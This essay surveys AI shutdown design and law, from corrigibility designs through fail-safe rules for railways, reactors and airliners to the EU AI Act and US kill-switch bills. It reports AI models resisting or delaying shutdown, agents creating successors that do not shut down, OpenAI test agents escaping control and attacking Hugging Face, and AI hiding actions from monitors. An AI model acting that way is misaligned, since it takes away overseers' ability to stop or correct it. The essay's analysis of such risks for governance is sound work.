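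Asking a model whether it minds being switched off is not enough to check whether it accepts shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) scores replies about shutdown by their intended effect and ignores their tone, so a polite attempt at delay counts as resistance. But this scores only what the model writes, and it may act differently.

The designs differ in what anyone could check and in what further training might undo:

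| Design | Has training produced it? | What could someone check? | What could remove it from a modified copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring interruptions | Proved for Q-learning and modified Sarsa | The learning rule, by reading the code | Retraining with a different rule |
| Deferring when uncertain | Shown in simulations of simple choices | Whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy | More data, which makes it more confident |
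| No preference about run length | Yes, in gridworlds | How often it chooses each length | Rewards for total output |
| Obedience ranked first | Benavoli and colleagues leave this open | The ranking, if it is in conventional code | Deleting or bypassing that code |
| Shutdown as the main goal | Conitzer reports no experiment | Whether a capable AI presses the button | Training that puts the task first |

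If the AI presses the button in a test of Conitzer's design, the valve works. A test in which it doesn't press the button is harder to interpret, because the AI may be too weak to get out, or it may be strong enough but have a different goal.

Modified copies are a problem for all five designs. Companies that retrain a model for their own work may weaken the shutdown property without noticing. Some would have a motive to remove it, since neutral or very deferential agents get less done. Agents can also create other agents. An early definition of corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, required an agent to preserve people's control as it modified itself and created new agents. Thornley's narrower version of the shutdown problem omits this requirement, so an agent could satisfy that version and still create another agent that doesn't shut down.

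Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress in keeping agents from resisting shutdown but have no robust solution, so companies still need limits outside the model.

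## What the law requires of failure and shutdown

Limits outside the model cost money, and some companies won't build them unless they have to. Makers of railway signals, reactors and airliners have to build such limits because the law makes somebody responsible for showing how the equipment behaves when it fails, but very few AI laws assign that responsibility.

### Signals, reactors and airliners

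In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* of railway signals requires control circuits that affect the safety of trains to follow "the closed circuit principle", with an exception for one kind of trackside equipment. The Code's *Principle, closed circuit* defines such a circuit as one that normally carries current and, when interrupted, puts whatever it controls into its "most restrictive condition". For a signal, that usually means red, so a broken wire stops trains.

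Another rule in the same part sets a measurable test for train detection. Many railways detect trains by sending a small current along the rails to a relay. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the relay loses its current and drops, which turns the signal behind the train red. An inspector can imitate a train by connecting a resistance of 0.06 ohms across dry rails, and the relay must drop. The same part also requires that a failed lamp not make a signal less restrictive. If red above green means "proceed slowly", the signal must not show green alone when the red lamp fails.

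Closed circuits protect against a loss of current, but not against current that keeps flowing when it should have stopped. Rust or sand on the rails can insulate a train's wheels, so an occupied line looks empty. The rules don't treat this as a violation in itself, but a railway that knows of the problem must take adequate measures to protect its trains. Railways must also record which software version each site should be running. The regulator can fine railways, manufacturers and contractors, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate offence.

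The rule for reactors leaves the engineer more choice. Criterion 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* covers the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. If the system loses power, becomes disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire or steam, it must fail into a safe state or "a state demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis". The second option is useful because some parts have no single safe position. A valve that closes when the power fails may contain radioactive steam, but it may also cut off cooling water.

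The licence applicant must demonstrate this in a safety analysis report. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, check most of the criteria for control equipment system by system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of an operator that breaks the rules.

The US is loosening this system. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes a voluntary alternative, approved in March 2026, that lets applicants propose their own measures of risk and use probability calculations to show that the design meets them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* adds that the regulator proposed a much larger rewrite in July and hoped to have a final version ready for review around the end of the year. An AI developer could follow the older method now by naming the state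 its agent should end up in after each kind of failure and testing whether it gets there. The newer method would be much harder because it needs failure rates that nobody has measured.

The US rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, sets two requirements for any failure that would be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft with many deaths. The failure must be "extremely improbable", and it "must not result from a single failure". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), interprets "extremely improbable" as about once in a billion flight hours or less often. A design would still break the second requirement if the failure of one part could destroy the aircraft, even if that part failed only once in a trillion hours.

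The manufacturer has to show that it meets both requirements. By the rule of three, showing the first by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The manufacturer therefore submits an analysis of how each part can fail, how failures combine and what could disable several parts at once, and supports it with tests. The guidance doesn't assign a failure rate to software mistakes. It relies on engineers following a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of a mistake get worse.

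Since 2024 the rule has also dealt specifically with hidden failures. Suppose a backup can fail without anyone noticing for several flights, and the aircraft is lost if the main system then fails too. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure is at most 1 in 1,000, and that with the backup already broken, a catastrophe is no more likely than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. A design that only just met both limits would still fail the main requirement:

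$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

That is ten times too often.

The ban on single failures protects people only if the manufacturer recognises which failures are catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function that could push the nose down used one sensor at a time. Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds, so the ban didn't apply. Two crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors. An AI developer could make the same error by assuming that a clerk will catch its agent's mistakes.

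### Toyota's throttle software in court

Courts also judge fail-safes after an accident. In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing the passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial of *Bookout v. Toyota* in October 2013, the plaintiffs argued that the software had opened the throttle, while Toyota argued that the driver had made a mistake.

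Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined the source code with a team for more than a year, testified for the plaintiffs. The engine computer ran many small programs called tasks, one of which calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the fail-safes. Barr testified that corrupted memory could stop this task while the computer kept running, so the throttle could stay open without most of its fail-safes. A watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer when the software stops responding, did not reliably detect that the task had stopped.

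A check involving a second chip could still close the throttle. But Barr testified that if the driver was already braking when the task stopped running, the check might not act until the driver took a foot off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. If Barr was right, the design did not meet a basic condition for failing harmlessly, because reaching a safe state depended on the part that had failed.

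The jury awarded 3 million dollars in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

The jury found it more likely than not that a defect caused the crash. The verdict does not establish which fault occurred, because a task that stops in this way may leave no trace. In 2011, NASA investigators reported that they had not found an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, though they did not rule one out. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed the evidence.

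The case still mattered to manufacturers, because the plaintiffs won without reproducing the exact failure, by showing that the fail-safes were badly arranged. A plaintiff harmed by an AI agent could challenge its harness in the same way. Challenging the model would be harder, because its weights can't be read line by line like source code.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In late July 2012 it updated the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function, and the update reused the setting that had once switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated the old function, which kept sending orders even after customers' orders were complete, because years earlier Knight had moved the code that checked for completion.

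According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over 460 million dollars. While looking for the cause, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those as well.

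Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the SEC's first under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Knight had a limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight also had no control that compared outgoing orders with customers' orders. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

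Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. But a kill function can't cancel completed trades, and somebody usually has to notice the problem before using it. Knight was losing 10 million dollars a minute, so it needed the automatic limit more than a kill function. The invoice agent's hourly cap of 550,000 dollars is an automatic limit, because the harness enforces it even if nobody is watching.

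### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main requirements for stopping AI apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or manage critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three provisions deal with failure.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable the people overseeing the system to halt it in a safe state. Article 15(4) requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows, but doesn't require, the provider to achieve this with redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk.

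The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with any of the three provisions yet.

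The invoice agent moves half a million dollars an hour, but it probably isn't a high-risk system, because paying suppliers is not among the listed uses. If so, its owner could run it with no stop button and not breach Article 14.

Perez finds several gaps in the Act's rules on stopping a system. No public authority may use the stop that Article 14 requires. The deployer has to monitor risks by following the provider's instructions, and usually can't inspect the model. Each party has to notify the next, but no one has to confirm that the system has stopped. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from 2 to 15 days, which would have been far too long in Knight's case.

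The duties can also move to a company less able to carry them out. A hospital supplier that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. The original provider must cooperate, but mainly to help the supplier show that the modified system complies with the Act. If the original provider still runs the underlying model, it may be the only company that can stop the model.

The Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such an order up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The order concerns the model's availability on the market, so it may not stop an agent that is already running.

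The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The railway rule can be short because the industry already agrees on which signals are more restrictive. AI has no such ranking, and what is safe for an invoice agent could be dangerous for a hospital's triage system, so a single definition would be a mistake. Regulators could borrow the approach of Criterion 23 and require each provider to name its system's safe state, justify the choice and demonstrate that the system reaches it.

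### Machines and defective products

Two other European laws may affect AI sooner. One is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It keeps the traditional requirements that a fault in the controls or power supply must not create a danger and that most machines must have an emergency stop. It also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their controls must not make them act beyond their defined task and the space in which they may move, which amounts to a legal safety envelope. If a learned component with changing behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it, not just the manufacturer.

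The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. It also makes defects easier to prove than they were in the Toyota case, where experts had to spend more than a year reading code. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

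These presumptions could make duties such as Article 14 matter more. A manufacturer whose machine had no working stop, despite a rule requiring one, would start the case at a disadvantage. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It would not cover the firm whose invoice agent paid a forger, so that firm would have to rely on its contract with the software supplier.

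### Seven binding laws among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something:

| Law | Who can or must act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can interrupt; deployers must suspend use | Reason to think the system presents a risk | The running system |
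| Korea, informatization law | The head of any central government agency can require a shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, AI law (2026) | A minister can order a company to end a violation | A breach found by investigation | The service |
| Vietnam, AI law (2026) | Developers and providers must act; agencies can order a suspension or recall | A serious incident | The running system |
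| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service; regulators can order it | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours | A licensee removes the ability to label AI content | That licensee's use |

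None of the forty defines a safe state, sets the order in which to stop an agent's parts, or specifies who may restart the agent. Only the EU, Korean informatization and Vietnamese laws in the table provide for stopping a system while it runs.

Under the Korean law, an agency head can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown function, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build in the function. A company that never did so might argue that it therefore has "good cause" not to comply, which the law accepts as an excuse. Korea's newer AI law doesn't close this gap, although it funds research into how the shutdown might work.

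According to Perez, Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can ask for a suspension if they find a risk of serious harm, without waiting for an incident.

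Perez's count of seven leaves out measures against a single user and laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas law that requires the state to suspend or restrict driverless vehicles that aren't in safe condition. So more than seven laws allow someone to stop an AI system, but no equivalent of the vehicle code exists for payment agents or programming agents.

Companies' own policies don't fill the gap, because the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover whether to develop or release a model, not how to stop one that is running. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter security controls and isolated its testing, but continued developing it.

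### American bills

The United States has no federal law for stopping AI systems. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export control, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed that September, doesn't mention halting a system.

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified copy under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Neither law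 gives the official who receives the report the power to stop the model.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety and to consider a kill switch among other measures, as The Indian Express (2026) reported. The order doesn't require any company to build a kill switch.

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* summarizes the bill. It would apply to AI that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to develop, if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least 500 million dollars a year from it. The company would have to be able to restrict users, disable particular abilities, reduce the system's computing power or shut it down completely.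 The company might also have to move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a defined incident, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

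Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports proposed fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company with the minimum qualifying revenue earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so even the smaller maximum fine would exceed its daily AI revenue. A company earning $100 million a day would still make more by ignoring an emergency order than it would lose to the fine.

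A separate proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US but let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy, a Republican, tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, which required every senator's consent, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. A fourth bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct the government's standards institute to write guidance on controlling agents.

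None of these bills had become law by early October. Perez records that the House had referred the Kill Switch Act to a subcommittee. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to use existing law instead. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with exploitable flaws (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

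IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

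OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. The reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public, and other laboratories' problems wouldn't excuse inadequate safeguards. But the nuisance claim may be hard to prove because the July attack mainly harmed one company, so the state also has to rely on harm that might have happened to others.

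California is seeking penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe 200,000 dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's other demands matter more: it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court has ruled yet, but if the state wins, a judge could in effect set safety rules for OpenAI that the legislature hasn't set for the industry.

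### Whether the law should require an off switch

Supporters argue that companies won't build enough capacity to stop their systems on their own initiative. A switch costs money every year and may never be needed, and the people harmed by not having one may not be the company's customers. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The company that ran the survey had forecast 60%. In Perez's incident data, too, when nobody stopped an agentic system, there was usually no technical means of stopping it.

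A statute could also restrain the government. The government published no specific finding to support its export order of June 2026. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Kill Switch Act would give a company reasons to cite and a court to go to, but it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped, expire unless renewed and specify what would allow the system to resume.

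Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen, but having no standard carries a similar danger. At Lac-Mégantic, no rule covered how the safety device responded to a loss of power. A rule requiring companies to show that a system stops under realistic conditions would be harder to satisfy on paper than one requiring them to have a shutdown switch.

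Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this by covering only very large models. However, a prescription program built on one of those models would stop working when the model did, even without its own switch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that officials could disrupt work overnight if they used the power too readily. The bill provides for moving services to a backup, but this helps only if the backup has enough capacity and businesses have tried it.

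The Indian Express notes that hackers might also exploit a kill switch, and a false stop of a widely used model would affect thousands of organisations at once. The Kill Switch Act does not cover copies of published models that other people run on their own computers, although these may be the hardest to stop.

The July incident is a poor argument for the bill it inspired. The Act would cover AI that a company offers to outside users and earns money from, but one of the models in the attack had not been released. Even if the Act had applied, Homeland Security could not have known to order OpenAI to stop, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

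Requiring companies to keep a tested stop is therefore easier to justify than letting officials order its use. A stop helps in ordinary failures as well as disasters, and a company can prove that it works before anything goes wrong. If Congress revives the Kill Switch Act, it should extend the duty to models that companies use only internally, and require agents' activity to be traceable to whoever runs them. Those two changes would have been more useful in July than a government order.
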